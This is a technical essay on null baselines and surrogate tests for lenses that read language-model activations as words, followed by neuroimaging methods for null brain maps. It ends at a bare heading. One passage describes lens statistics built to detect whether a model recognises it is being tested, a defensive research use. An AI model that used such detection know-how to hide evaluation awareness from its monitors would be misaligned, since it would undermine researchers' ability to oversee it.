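# Null baselines for interpretability methods that read model activations as words

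## How lenses turn activations into words, and what a null baseline does

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long vector of numbers. Each layer of the model revises that vector, and the vector's value at a given layer is an activation. A lens translates an activation into words by giving every token in the model's vocabulary a score. Researchers read the highest-scoring tokens as a description of what the model represents at that point.

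A lens returns a ranked list of words for any vector, even one made of random numbers. The top words may look meaningful by luck or because of how the vocabulary is arranged in the model's vector space. A null baseline is the set of readouts that the same procedure gives when the claimed effect is absent. Researchers use it to see how meaningful a list can look for reasons unrelated to the claim.

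Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My grandmother died in March. How should I store her letters?" A researcher applies a lens at the full stop after "March" and finds *sorry*, *loss*, *grief* and *sympathy* near the top of the resulting word list, though the user wrote none of them. This may be evidence that the model represents the bereavement, or the words might have come up anyway.

### From one activation to a ranked list

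At each layer the model has one vector for that full stop. The layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. In the 1,558-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

After the last layer, two operations turn the vector into a prediction of the next token. The first is normalisation, which in many recent models means dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. The second scores each token using the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector (multiply entry by entry, then add up). The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one,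 without changing the tokens' ranking.

A lens borrows these closing steps and applies them early. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took GPT-2's vectors from intermediate layers, put them straight through the final operations and got sensible guesses at the next token, often well before the last layer. This is the logit lens. It can work because each layer only adds to a running total, which tends to keep the vector in the same coordinates throughout. Two later lenses insert a correction for the coordinates that do shift. With h for the activation:

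| Lens | Readout | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W_U norm(h)) | There is none |
| Tuned lens | softmax(W_U norm(A h + c)) | Training A and c to match the model's final output |
| J-lens | softmax(W_U norm(J h)) | Averaging derivatives of the final layer |

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, where they also found that the logit lens failed on several models released after GPT-2. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a constant vector c to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output distribution.

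The J-lens, or Jacobian lens, comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compute how a small change to h would change the final-layer vector at the same token and at later ones. They average the resulting matrix of derivatives over positions and over a thousand prompts to get J, one matrix per layer. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging is meant to capture what an activation disposes the model to say in general and remove the effect of how any one context uses it.

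Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's readout differed from the logit lens's almost entirely because of c. This is a problem because c is a constant, so it contributes the same thing to the list for every activation.

It is less settled how far the J-lens can be trusted. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on six sets of prompts that required the model to compute a known intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered the concept more reliably than either rival method, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two of the six sets. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reports a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B that succeeded on several tests but failed on poetry and arithmetic. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers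 of that much smaller model. A lens that does well on average can still return a meaningless list at a particular full stop.

Unlike a lens, a probe needs labels. The researcher collects activations labelled, for example, "bereaved" or "not bereaved", and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. A probe therefore answers one question chosen in advance, while a lens ranks the whole vocabulary. In the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution that high probe accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

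### What decides a word's place in the list

The formulas look as if normalisation might complicate the ranking. It doesn't, as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, show in a few lines. Write u for a token's row of W_U, Γ for the diagonal matrix of learned gains and r for the root-mean-square size of J h. The token's score is

⟨u, Γ J h⟩ / r = ⟨Jᵀ Γ u, h⟩ / r.

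The divisor r is the same for every token, and softmax preserves order, so tokens are ranked by the inner product of h with a fixed vector for each token, its J-lens vector v = Jᵀ Γ u. Gurnee and colleagues leave the gain out of their definition, but the idea is the same.

An inner product is the length of one vector times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. When we compare tokens against the same activation h, the length of h is the same for all of them. The inner products for *grief* and *guitar* therefore differ only because of the angle each token's J-lens vector makes with h and the length of that J-lens vector. The length of the J-lens vector depends on the token and the layer, not on the prompt.

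### The claim and the test statistic

The grief example simplifies a real experiment. Gurnee and colleagues wrote nine prompts in which a user mentions a recent loss while asking about something practical, and chose *sorry*, *loss*, *grief* and *sympathy* as the words to look for. At each token, they took the highest-ranked word's median rank across a band of middle layers, then kept the best value from anywhere in the user's message. The words ranked at or near the top more often in the finished chatbot than in the same model before assistant training. Nanda was impressed that the model seemed to store a summary such as grief on a full stop, but expects the J-lens to give "many false positives" and would like data on how many.

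Comparing the two models gives evidence about what assistant training changed, but not about how surprising it is to find grief words at one full stop in one model. Judging that requires a number and something to compare it with.

The test statistic is a single score computed from the readout by a rule fixed beforehand. It can be based on ranks or on other measures, such as probabilities. To detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log-probability of two words, *fictional* and *simulation*, subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated control words, and averaged the result over the middle layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) sums probability over "buckets" of words and tries three versions: the evaluation or deployment bucket alone, the evaluation bucket minus a control bucket, and the evaluation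 bucket minus the deployment bucket. It takes its range of layers from the earlier Anthropic work rather than using its own labels to choose them.

For the full stop, a reasonable statistic, T, is the mean log-probability of the four grief words minus the mean for the control words, averaged over layers chosen in advance. The subtraction removes anything that raises all words equally, but it isn't a null baseline, because it doesn't show how large T gets by chance. It also doesn't remove differences between the two sets of words. The control words in the Anthropic study were concrete nouns like *recipe* and *guitar*, and *sorry* might score higher than those in a conversation about almost anything.

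### Surrogates and the p-value

To find out how large T gets by chance, the researcher makes surrogates. A surrogate is an artificial or resampled stand-in for one part of the real case: a different activation, a different list of four words, a different prompt, even a different model. The researcher computes T for each surrogate exactly as for the real case, and the resulting values make up the null distribution. If there are m surrogates and b of them score at least as high as the real case, the p-value is

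p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

With 999 surrogates, 11 of which match or beat the real score, p is 12/1,000, or 0.012.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why one is added to both the numerator and the denominator. If the null hypothesis is true and no two scores tie, nothing distinguishes the real score from the m surrogate scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. The chance that at most b surrogates beat it is therefore exactly (b + 1)/(m + 1).

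The more natural-looking b/m is an unbiased estimate of the same tail probability, but using it as a p-value produces too many false positives. With 19 surrogates and a threshold of 0.01, b/m passes whenever no surrogate beats the real score. This happens one time in 20 under the null, so the true error rate is five times the nominal 1%. The number of false positives grows with the number of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had a real effect, and no correction for multiple testing can raise a p-value of zero. A researcher who tested every token in GPT-2's vocabulary in the same way should expect about 50 such p-values.

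The correct formula also makes plain what a small number of surrogates can support. Nineteen of them can never give a p-value below 0.05.

### Why the surrogate is the hypothesis

The argument about ranks assumed that nothing distinguishes the real score from the others under the null. This property is called exchangeability. Scores are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so someone who saw all m + 1 values without labels could only guess which was real. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) explains that the real data set and the resampled ones are exchangeable if the null hypothesis is true, and that the real one differs from the others if it is false. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains that, given exchangeability or a similar invariance, the chance of a p-value at or below any threshold α is at most α.

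Exchangeability depends on how the researcher makes the surrogates, and no formula can guarantee it. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, distinguish two kinds of test that people often confuse. In a Monte Carlo test, the null hypothesis is that the data come from a specific distribution, and the surrogates are independent draws from it. In a permutation test, the null hypothesis is that some operation, such as shuffling labels, does not change the distribution of the data, and the surrogates are shuffled copies of the data.

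For the full stop, if the surrogates are random directions with every direction equally likely, the null hypothesis is that the real activation is also a draw from that distribution. A tiny p-value then rejects a hypothesis that probably nobody believes of any activation in any trained model. If the surrogates are full-stop activations from messages in which nobody has died, the null hypothesis is that bereavement makes no difference to T at a full stop, which is close to the denial of the original claim. If the researcher keeps the activation and draws other lists of four words from a pool, the null hypothesis is that the grief words are nothing special among the words in that pool.

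These baselines can disagree without any of them being wrong. If none of 999 random directions matches the real score, while 240 of 999 activations taken at full stops in other sad messages do, the p-values are 0.001 and 0.241. The activation is not a random direction, and there is no good evidence that it carries anything more specific than sadness. Reporting only the first p-value would be accurate, but that value tests a hypothesis few readers will have in mind.

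Gong and colleagues include the least demanding kind of baseline in their evaluation, one that shuffles the ranking of tokens and candidate phrases uniformly at random at each layer. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, this shuffle puts at least one of the four grief words in the top ten about once in 1,250 tries. That is a useful minimum, but a lens that simply favoured common words could easily beat it, at this full stop or any other.

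Any null baseline tests only the readout. Researchers can also intervene by changing an activation along a token's direction and observing what the model does. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the J-lens to a different architecture, Mamba, treats whether a lens reads well and whether interventions work as related but separate questions. A successful intervention would strengthen the grief claim with evidence about the model's behavior, which a small p-value doesn't provide.

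### Rival explanations for the grief words

A useful way to choose surrogates is to start from the explanations that would make the finding uninteresting. At the full stop there are at least four:

- The words are common. A lens may favour frequent tokens wherever it is applied. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens on one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, systematically favoured some tokens over others by comparison with the model's final output. Word lists of similar frequency would test this.

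- The words have long embedding rows. A longer row of W_U makes for more extreme scores, and, as Nanda notes, reading only the top of a list favours tokens whose scores vary most. The surrogates here are word lists with rows of similar length.

- The prompt already contains the words, or near relatives of them. The user did write "died", and the lens may be picking up little more than its associations. On two of the models that Belrose and colleagues examined, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. A message that begins "My phone died in March" keeps the word and drops the bereavement.

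- The researcher looked in many places. With 25 layers and 30 token positions there are 750 lists to inspect, and even independent uniform shuffles would put a grief word in the top ten of at least one of them about 45 per cent of the time. The remedy is to give every surrogate the same search over layers and positions that the real case had.

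## What embedding geometry puts into a readout without any content

A lens scores every activation against the same set of token vectors. The J-lens uses the J-lens vectors, and the logit lens uses the rows of W_U multiplied by the learned gains. The lengths of these vectors and the angles between them affect which words rank highest, even when the lens reads a meaningless vector.

### Long rows

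If the entries of a random vector h are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then h is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point in any direction. The score of a token with vector v is the dot product of h and v, so it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation equal to the length of v. Tokens with longer vectors don't score higher on average, but their scores vary more, so they tend to appear more often at the top of a list.

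Modest differences in vector length matter a great deal there. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary have vectors of length 1.5, the rest have length 1, and the list includes every token scoring above 4.

| Vector length | Number of tokens | Chance of scoring above 4 | Expected number on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,500 | 0.00383 | 9.6 |
| 1.0 | 47,500 | 0.0000317 | 1.5 |

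The 5% of tokens with long vectors fill about 86% of the list because, for them, a score of 4 is only 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds 2.67 standard deviations far more often than it exceeds 4. If their length were 1.1 instead of 1.5, they would still fill about 19% of the list, nearly four times their share of the vocabulary.

The same tokens also appear often at the bottom of the list, because reversing h reverses every score. Their average rank over many random directions is therefore unremarkable, so checking only average ranks will miss the problem. Differences in embedding length also affect p-values. If a researcher compares a word whose embedding has length 1.5 with surrogate words whose embeddings have length 1, the word will pass a 5% threshold for about 14% of random directions.

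The lengths of 1.5 and 1 are illustrative, and real rows may differ less. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports that row lengths in Pythia, a family of open models, are roughly normally distributed, and suggests that embeddings generally lie near the surface of a sphere. But rows of W_U with equal lengths can still produce J-lens vectors with different lengths, since J stretches some directions more than others, so the lengths to check are those of the J-lens vectors at the layer in use.

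Neel Nanda raises this problem about Anthropic's finding that English seems to be the model's more natural internal language. English tokens may have slightly longer rows, perhaps because they are more common. This is a guess, and Nanda still thinks the evidence on balance favours English as the default.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Geometry can also prevent a token from outscoring all others. Suppose a token's row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, with positive weights that sum to one. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them, whatever the activation.

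A token can never have the highest logit if its unembedding row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex region that contains them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) introduces an exact test for these tokens and applies it to translation and language models. It reports finding them in limited cases and describes them as "not of grave importance".

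Multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted averages, so a token that can never rank first under the logit lens can never rank first under the J-lens either. The converse fails because, if J flattens some directions, a vector that was outside the hull can end up inside it. The J-lens may therefore have more of these tokens than the model does. These tokens matter mainly for a test statistic that uses only the top word, since a token that can't rank first may still rank second.

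### A ranking that every activation shares

Real activations are not isotropic. If they cluster around a mean μ that is far from zero, each score splits into two parts:

⟨v, h⟩ = ⟨v, μ⟩ + ⟨v, h − μ⟩.

The first part differs between tokens but is the same for every prompt, so every list blends a fixed ranking with one that depends on the prompt. When μ is large compared with the typical deviations from it, the fixed ranking dominates and unrelated prompts give similar words.

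The mean of the token vectors adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't change the ranking. But it raises the cosine similarity between tokens, which makes any group of words appear more similar on cosine-based measures.

Unequal spread, or anisotropy, among the token vectors matters as well. Let Σ be their covariance matrix. Across the vocabulary, the scores from two activations h₁ and h₂ have correlation

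h₁ᵀ Σ h₂ / √(h₁ᵀ Σ h₁ · h₂ᵀ Σ h₂).

If the token vectors spread equally in all directions, the correlation between the token scores from h₁ and h₂ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and two random directions give nearly unrelated token lists. If one direction holds most of the spread, the correlation depends mainly on where h₁ and h₂ lie along it, so two unrelated vectors tend to give either similar lists or roughly reversed ones.

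Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrices of three open models, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the rows extend furthest and gives each a singular value measuring how far. The first singular value was 5.9 times the second in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B. Miyashita did not subtract the mean row first, so some of that lead may come from the mean and have no effect on rankings. Some of it probably does affect rankings, because the tokens furthest along the first direction in GPT-OSS-120B are punctuation and words such as *and*, *the*, *a*, *to* and *for*, and an activation with a component in that direction will raise their scores whatever else it contains.

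### Frequent tokens and hubs

The tokens that benefit from a shared ranking are often the common ones. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) measured this in the final predictions of five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. The study gave each model 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three collections of text, and counted how many passages had a given token among the ten most likely continuations. If every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 appeared equally often, each would be in about ten of these lists. The study called a token a hub if it appeared in at least 100. Every model had at least one token that appeared in more than 10,000.

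The leading hubs were newlines, commas, *the*, *and* and *in*. Among hubs, the rank correlation between how many lists a token appeared in and its frequency in the text was at least 0.63 for every model. The correlation also depended on the kind of text. For Pythia reading Pile10k, a mixed collection, it was 0.71 with frequencies from that collection but only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books. A frequency table built from novels may therefore be a poor guide to which words come up easily in a chat.

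Nielsen and colleagues call these hubs benign, which is true for prediction. When Pythia's top guess on Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, against 28% for other tokens. But hubs are a nuisance for someone reading the list as a description of what the model represents. A comma is a good guess at the next token in almost any message, so it gives no information about bereavement. Nielsen and colleagues studied final predictions rather than intermediate layers, so their figures don't show how strong the effect is in a J-lens readout.

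A different set of hubs appears when a researcher compares rows of W_U with each other by distance, for example to find words similar to *grief*. In all five models, the hubs under Euclidean distance were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces, padding tokens and word fragments, and they had no correlation with frequency. Hubs appear partly because the space has many dimensions. Random points in 300 dimensions are nearly all about the same distance apart, so a point slightly nearer the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others. This doesn't fully explain the hubs, because three of the models had junk hubs even though their distances were not so similar.

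The forum study that found the J-lens worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 shows how far token frequency can distort a comparison. The study was small, and its author, a self-described beginner, fitted J on 30 text sequences and later on 150, far fewer than Anthropic used. It tested how highly each lens ranked the model's eventual prediction on 60 prompts. GPT-2's final operations add a bonus to each token's score that doesn't depend on the activation or the lens, and this bonus correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency.

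Removing the bonus for common tokens worsened the right token's median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Much of the lenses' apparent success had come from favouring common tokens, which are often right. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so frequency doesn't explain the gap between them here.

### Outlier dimensions

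A few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values on most inputs. If such an outlier dimension has a value near K for every prompt, it adds about K times the matching entry of v to each token's score. This contribution is part of the fixed ranking ⟨v, μ⟩, and one or two coordinates account for most of that ranking.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models and found that they work with the unembedding matrix to favour frequent tokens. The remaining dimensions can together outweigh the outliers when the right prediction is a rarer word. In Pythia-12b, most of the last layer's outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. Removing the last layer's outlier dimensions may therefore leave in place those that affect a readout from a middle layer.

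The forum study came across outlier dimensions by accident. It simplified the J-lens by keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J and setting the others to zero, and the J-lens then beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces, and the surviving entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The simplified lens ignored most of what distinguished one prompt from another, yet its score improved. Counting the distinct top tokens over a varied set of prompts takes a minute and would catch many failures like this one.

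### Vectors close to zero

Researchers also apply lenses to vectors that are not activations, such as differences between activations or the weights of single neurons, and some of these vectors are tiny. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to gradients, the changes that a training step would make to a model's weights. In one example, they computed the changes that would make GPT-2 medium complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", and applied the lens to the 4,096 vectors in one layer's changes. The top token for the longest vectors, with lengths of up to 1.2, was *Paris*. The top tokens for the shortest, with lengths around 0.001, were a comma, *the* and *and*, the same tokens the lens returns for a vector of zeros.

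GPT-2's normalisation explains this. It divides a vector by the square root of the sum of its variance and 0.00001, a constant that prevents division by zero, then applies the gains and adds a fixed learned vector. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 dimensions, so a vector of length 0.001 has a variance of about a billionth, far below the constant. The division leaves it at about 1% of the usual size, and the learned vector far outweighs it. A vector of length 0.033 comes out at about 30%, which is enough to affect the list. Katz and colleagues' own vectors of that length did give different words, including *sheriff* and *turtle*.

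Their remedy is to rescale every vector to a standard length before applying the lens. After rescaling, more of the gradient vectors gave words related to the target. Surrogates also need rescaling, because a set of very short random vectors would give the comma list every time and make almost any real activation look special.

In models whose normalisation only divides and applies gains, a short vector gives the same ranking as a longer one in the same direction. But if the vector is short enough for the small constant in the normalisation's denominator to matter, the probabilities flatten out, and a statistic based on log-probabilities, such as the difference T between grief words and control words, shrinks towards zero.

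### Related words arrive together

Words with related meanings tend to have nearby vectors. In GPT-2 medium, the nearest neighbours of *police* include *cops*, *Officers*, *NYPD* and *LAPD*, and those of *Nissan* include *Mazda*, *Hyundai*, *Toyota* and *Honda* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*).

For an isotropic random direction, the scores of two tokens have a correlation equal to the cosine between their vectors. Suppose *grief* and *sympathy* both have vectors of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6. If *grief* scores 4, then *sympathy* has an expected score of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and its chance of also exceeding 4 is about 2.3%. Without knowing the score for *grief*, the chance would be 0.003%, about 700 times smaller. Each additional grief-related word is therefore much weaker evidence than the first. A baseline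 that shuffles tokens independently removes these correlations, so it makes a cluster of related words look far more surprising than it is.

Many of Miyashita's singular directions give orderly word lists, even though they come from W_U alone, with no prompt or activation. One in Gemma-2-2B begins with *Ironically*, *obviously*, *needlessly*, *unnecessarily*, *conceivably* and *inevitably*. A researcher who found those words at a full stop in a chat could easily believe that the model was privately judging the user. Another direction, in GPT-OSS-120B, gives *INTERNAL*, *VALID*, *RESULT* and *REQUIRED*. Not all directions give themed lists, however. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, most of the leading ones mixed unrelated languages and subjects.

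Random directions look even less orderly. Lee and colleagues list the tokens nearest to a random Gaussian vector in GPT-2 medium as *ranch*, *aval*, *neighb*, *Station*, *uden*, *onial*, *bys*, *bet*, *sig* and *onet*, which have no obvious theme. Singular directions are special because the rows vary most along them. An activation from a trained model probably falls somewhere between a random direction and a singular one, which is one reason to draw surrogates that match the covariance of real activations.

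Readers add some of the themes themselves. One direction in GPT-OSS-120B grouped *auditor*, *evangel*, *imperson*, *Avatar*, *vamp* and *sabot*. Miyashita suggests that it encodes authority, legitimacy and their subversion. That may be right, but most people could think of a theme that connects those six fragments, so whether a list has a theme needs a separate test.

### Geometry that random concepts share

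Similar problems arise when researchers study the token vectors themselves. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) took groups of words from WordNet, a database that files nouns under broader nouns, so that *dog* comes under *mammal* and *mammal* under *animal*. It estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories from the unembedding matrix of Gemma-2B. The main prediction was that the vector for a broad category is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the step from that category to a narrower one:

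animal · (mammal − animal) = 0.

The measured cosines were close to zero, as predicted. The study also reported that sets of categories, such as the kinds of animal, form the corners of polytopes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles and pyramids.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness, and on nonsense categories filled with random objects, neither of which should have this structure. They also replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one. Right angles and polytopes appeared in all these settings.

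They trace the right angles to a step called whitening, which the original study applies before measuring anything. Whitening subtracts the mean row and rescales the space so that the rows have equal variance in every direction, which pushes them towards mutual orthogonality. High dimensionality accounts for much of the remaining effect. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Polytopes arise just as easily, since a random point in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the hull of a modest number of others.

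Nested categories produce the predicted right angle whatever the words are. If a set of tokens has orthogonal rows of length 1, and each category is represented by the average of its members' rows, then a broad category with N members has an inner product of 1/N both with itself and with any narrower category inside it. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so the broad category's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the narrow and broad vectors. Golechha and colleagues make this point with invented categories called "blegg" and "lant", although their worked example adds the rows and the result holds for averages, not sums.

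Kiho Park replied for the original study to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique. Park agreed that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines but disputed the result about opposites, because the critics' plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten standard deviations from what random directions would give. Park also described new controls, which the revised study reports.

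One control replaces the true broad category with a randomly chosen one, and the cosine is then far from zero. This would happen even if no category vector meant anything. If a and b are unrelated, orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine between a − b and b is −0.71, because b appears on both sides. The control is therefore weak evidence for the study's claim that high-dimensional geometry alone doesn't explain the finding.

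Shuffling gives a better test. The study randomly reassigned the rows of W_U to words, which destroys meaning but keeps every *mammal* word inside the *animal* set. The right angles remained, as expected from the argument about nested categories. The study then estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so the narrow sample was no longer wholly inside the broad one. The real rows still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled rows gave cosines around −0.2.

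That negative value is close to the cosine of −0.24 expected when the rows are orthogonal, the category vectors are averages, and the broad category is twice the size of the narrow one. The expected cosine is negative because 30% of the narrow sample's words are missing from the broad sample. The real rows avoid this because the words left out resemble the words kept in. The same study found more direct evidence of this resemblance, since the category vectors picked out words held back from the estimation, but not after shuffling.

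Golechha and colleagues are therefore right that orthogonality and polytopes by themselves are poor evidence of meaning, but the trained rows do contain some category structure that shuffled rows lack, as the revised study reports. The claim about polytopes is still weaker, because Park defends it by citing how the study defines its vectors rather than a control that random categories fail. A commenter on the earlier critique repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and got the same shapes, but with corners closer to the centre than for animals, so the size of a polytope might be a better test statistic than its existence.

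*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical structure to which words appear near each other in text. It compares a theoretical prediction with the rows of a Gemma model and with word2vec, an older and much simpler method for learning word vectors. Each comparison uses a tree of 15 concepts and measures how much the k leading directions of the prediction and the data overlap. Random directions would overlap by k/15, so with k = 10 the overlap would be two-thirds even if the prediction and the data were unrelated.

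The study adds two shuffles to this baseline. The first assigns word vectors to concepts at random across the whole vocabulary, to test whether it matters that the tree contains the right words. The second keeps the right words but shuffles their places in the tree, to test the hierarchy. A finding that beats only the first shuffle could mean that animal words lie near each other, even if the model doesn't place *dog* under *mammal*.

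## What neuroimaging learned about null models for smooth brain maps

A brain map gives a number for each place in the brain, such as the cortex's thickness or its activity during a task. Neuroscientists often ask whether two maps match. Like researchers who use a lens to read model activations, they have found that unrelated things can match surprisingly well. To deal with this, they have built several kinds of surrogate map and measured how often each kind gives misleading results.

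### Why unrelated smooth maps correlate

Nearby places on a brain map tend to have similar values, a property called spatial autocorrelation. Some of it is biological, since gene expression changes gradually across the cortex, and some comes from the smoothing that researchers apply to images.

In an extreme case, a map might only rise or fall steadily from the front of the brain to the back. The direction of the slope is then its only information, however many regions it has. Two unrelated maps of this kind always correlate perfectly, at +1 or −1.

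The same thing happens to a lesser degree in real maps. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* that if the values at N places are independent, the correlation between two unrelated maps has a variance of 1/N. Autocorrelation reduces the effective number of independent places, so chance correlations still average zero but vary more.

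NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a July 2026 benchmark from a software package for comparing brain maps, puts the effective number of independent regions at roughly 10, whether the map has 70 regions or 400. Shuffling the values in a 200-region map removes the autocorrelation, so the null correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√200, or 0.071, and any correlation beyond ±0.139 counts as significant at the 5% level. If correlations between unrelated maps actually have a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.316, about 66% of them will pass that threshold, which is consistent with the 60–70% false-positive rates NiSpace measured for shuffling.

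Shuffling a brain map's values tests the hypothesis that they are in random order, which nobody believes. Using random directions as the null for an activation has the same problem.

### When a formula replaces the surrogates

Some software calculates the effect of smoothness with a formula. In cluster inference, for example, a program finds the places where brain activity exceeds a threshold and tests whether any connected cluster of these places is larger than noise would produce. Smoother noise produces larger clusters, so the formula has to assume something about the noise's autocorrelation.

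Anders Eklund and colleagues tested these formulas on real scans that contained no task effect. In an early comparison reported in Discover's *Inflated False Positives in fMRI*, they measured how often single-person analyses gave at least one significant cluster. The rate should have been 5%, but it was 10–40% for the package AFNI, depending on the settings, and approached 100% in some cases for another package, FSL. Discover's *fMRI and false positives* identifies spatial autocorrelation as a main cause and reports Eklund's view that the packages don't correct for it properly.

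Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson extended the test to group studies in *Cluster failure* (2016), using resting scans from 499 healthy people, and found false-positive rates of up to 70% for cluster inference. The formulas assumed that similarity falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, but in real scans the curve has a longer tail. Flandin and Friston replied that the results supported the formulas, as long as researchers used a strict threshold for forming clusters. But researchers also used looser thresholds, and the output didn't show that the assumption had failed.

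### Four ways to make a smooth surrogate

An alternative is to build surrogate maps that are as smooth as the real map but unrelated to the map it is compared with.

In the **spin test**, the researcher projects the folded surface of the cortex onto a sphere, rotates the sphere by a random angle, and projects the values back. The resulting surrogate map keeps the original values and their arrangement on the sphere but puts them at different anatomical locations.

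One difficulty with the spin test is the medial wall, an area on the inner side of each hemisphere with no cortex and so no data. Rotation moves this hole onto real cortex. *Spatial null models*, the documentation for a comparison by Ross Markello and Bratislav Misic, describes several versions of the test for maps divided into regions. One fills the gap with the value of the nearest region, so some values appear twice and others disappear. Two others drop any region that the hole covers completely. Two more assign every value exactly once, regardless of the hole, which can put a value some distance from its rotated position. The spin test also can't make surrogates for structures beneath the cortex, because it only works on a surface.

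**Variogram matching.** A variogram shows how different two places tend to be, on average, at each distance. In a smooth map it starts low and rises. The program BrainSMASH shuffles the map's values, smooths the result and adds noise:

surrogate = √|β| x + √|α| z.

Here x is the shuffled and smoothed map, z is random noise, and the program chooses α and β so that the surrogate's variogram matches the original's. It can then replace the surrogate's values with the original ones in rank order. The surrogate keeps the map's overall smoothness but not the rest of its pattern. The method needs only the distances between locations, so it works in the subcortex, but it assumes that one variogram describes the whole map. If a map is smooth at the front and rough at the back, the surrogates will be moderately smooth everywhere.

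**Moran randomisation** starts from a matrix of how close each place is to every other. The matrix's eigenvectors are patterns that range from broad slopes to fine ripples, and any map is a weighted sum of them. In the simplest version, the researcher randomly flips the signs of the weights. The surrogate map has the same amount of each pattern, but the patterns add up to a different map.

Like BrainSMASH, it does not require a spherical projection of the brain. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* used it on animal brains for which no such projection was available. It works poorly on very smooth maps, which may consist almost entirely of two or three patterns. Three patterns allow only eight combinations of signs, and NiSpace found that the null then has about eight distinct maps, however many surrogates the researcher draws. Some of these are nearly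 copies of the original map or of the original with its signs reversed.

Koussis and colleagues' method, eigenstrapping, builds null maps from geometric eigenmodes, the standing-wave patterns that the shape of a surface allows, from coarse to fine. On a sphere, the modes come in groups of three, five, seven and so on, and all the modes in a group have the same wavelength. On a real cortex, the wavelengths within a group are only similar, so the method first rescales the modes to remove the difference. It then mixes the modes within each group by a random rotation, reverses the rescaling and sums the modes using the original map's weights.

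The surrogate keeps the amount of variation at each wavelength but randomizes the location of the pattern and the alignment between coarse and fine detail. Koussis and colleagues show how this differs from a spin by projecting a picture of a face onto the cortex. After a spin, the face is somewhat distorted but still a face, whereas eigenstrapping leaves only blotches of similar smoothness. Eigenstrapping also works on solid structures in the subcortex and on surfaces with an edge, so the medial wall can stay where it is. However, the researcher has to choose how many modes to use.

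### How often they give false positives

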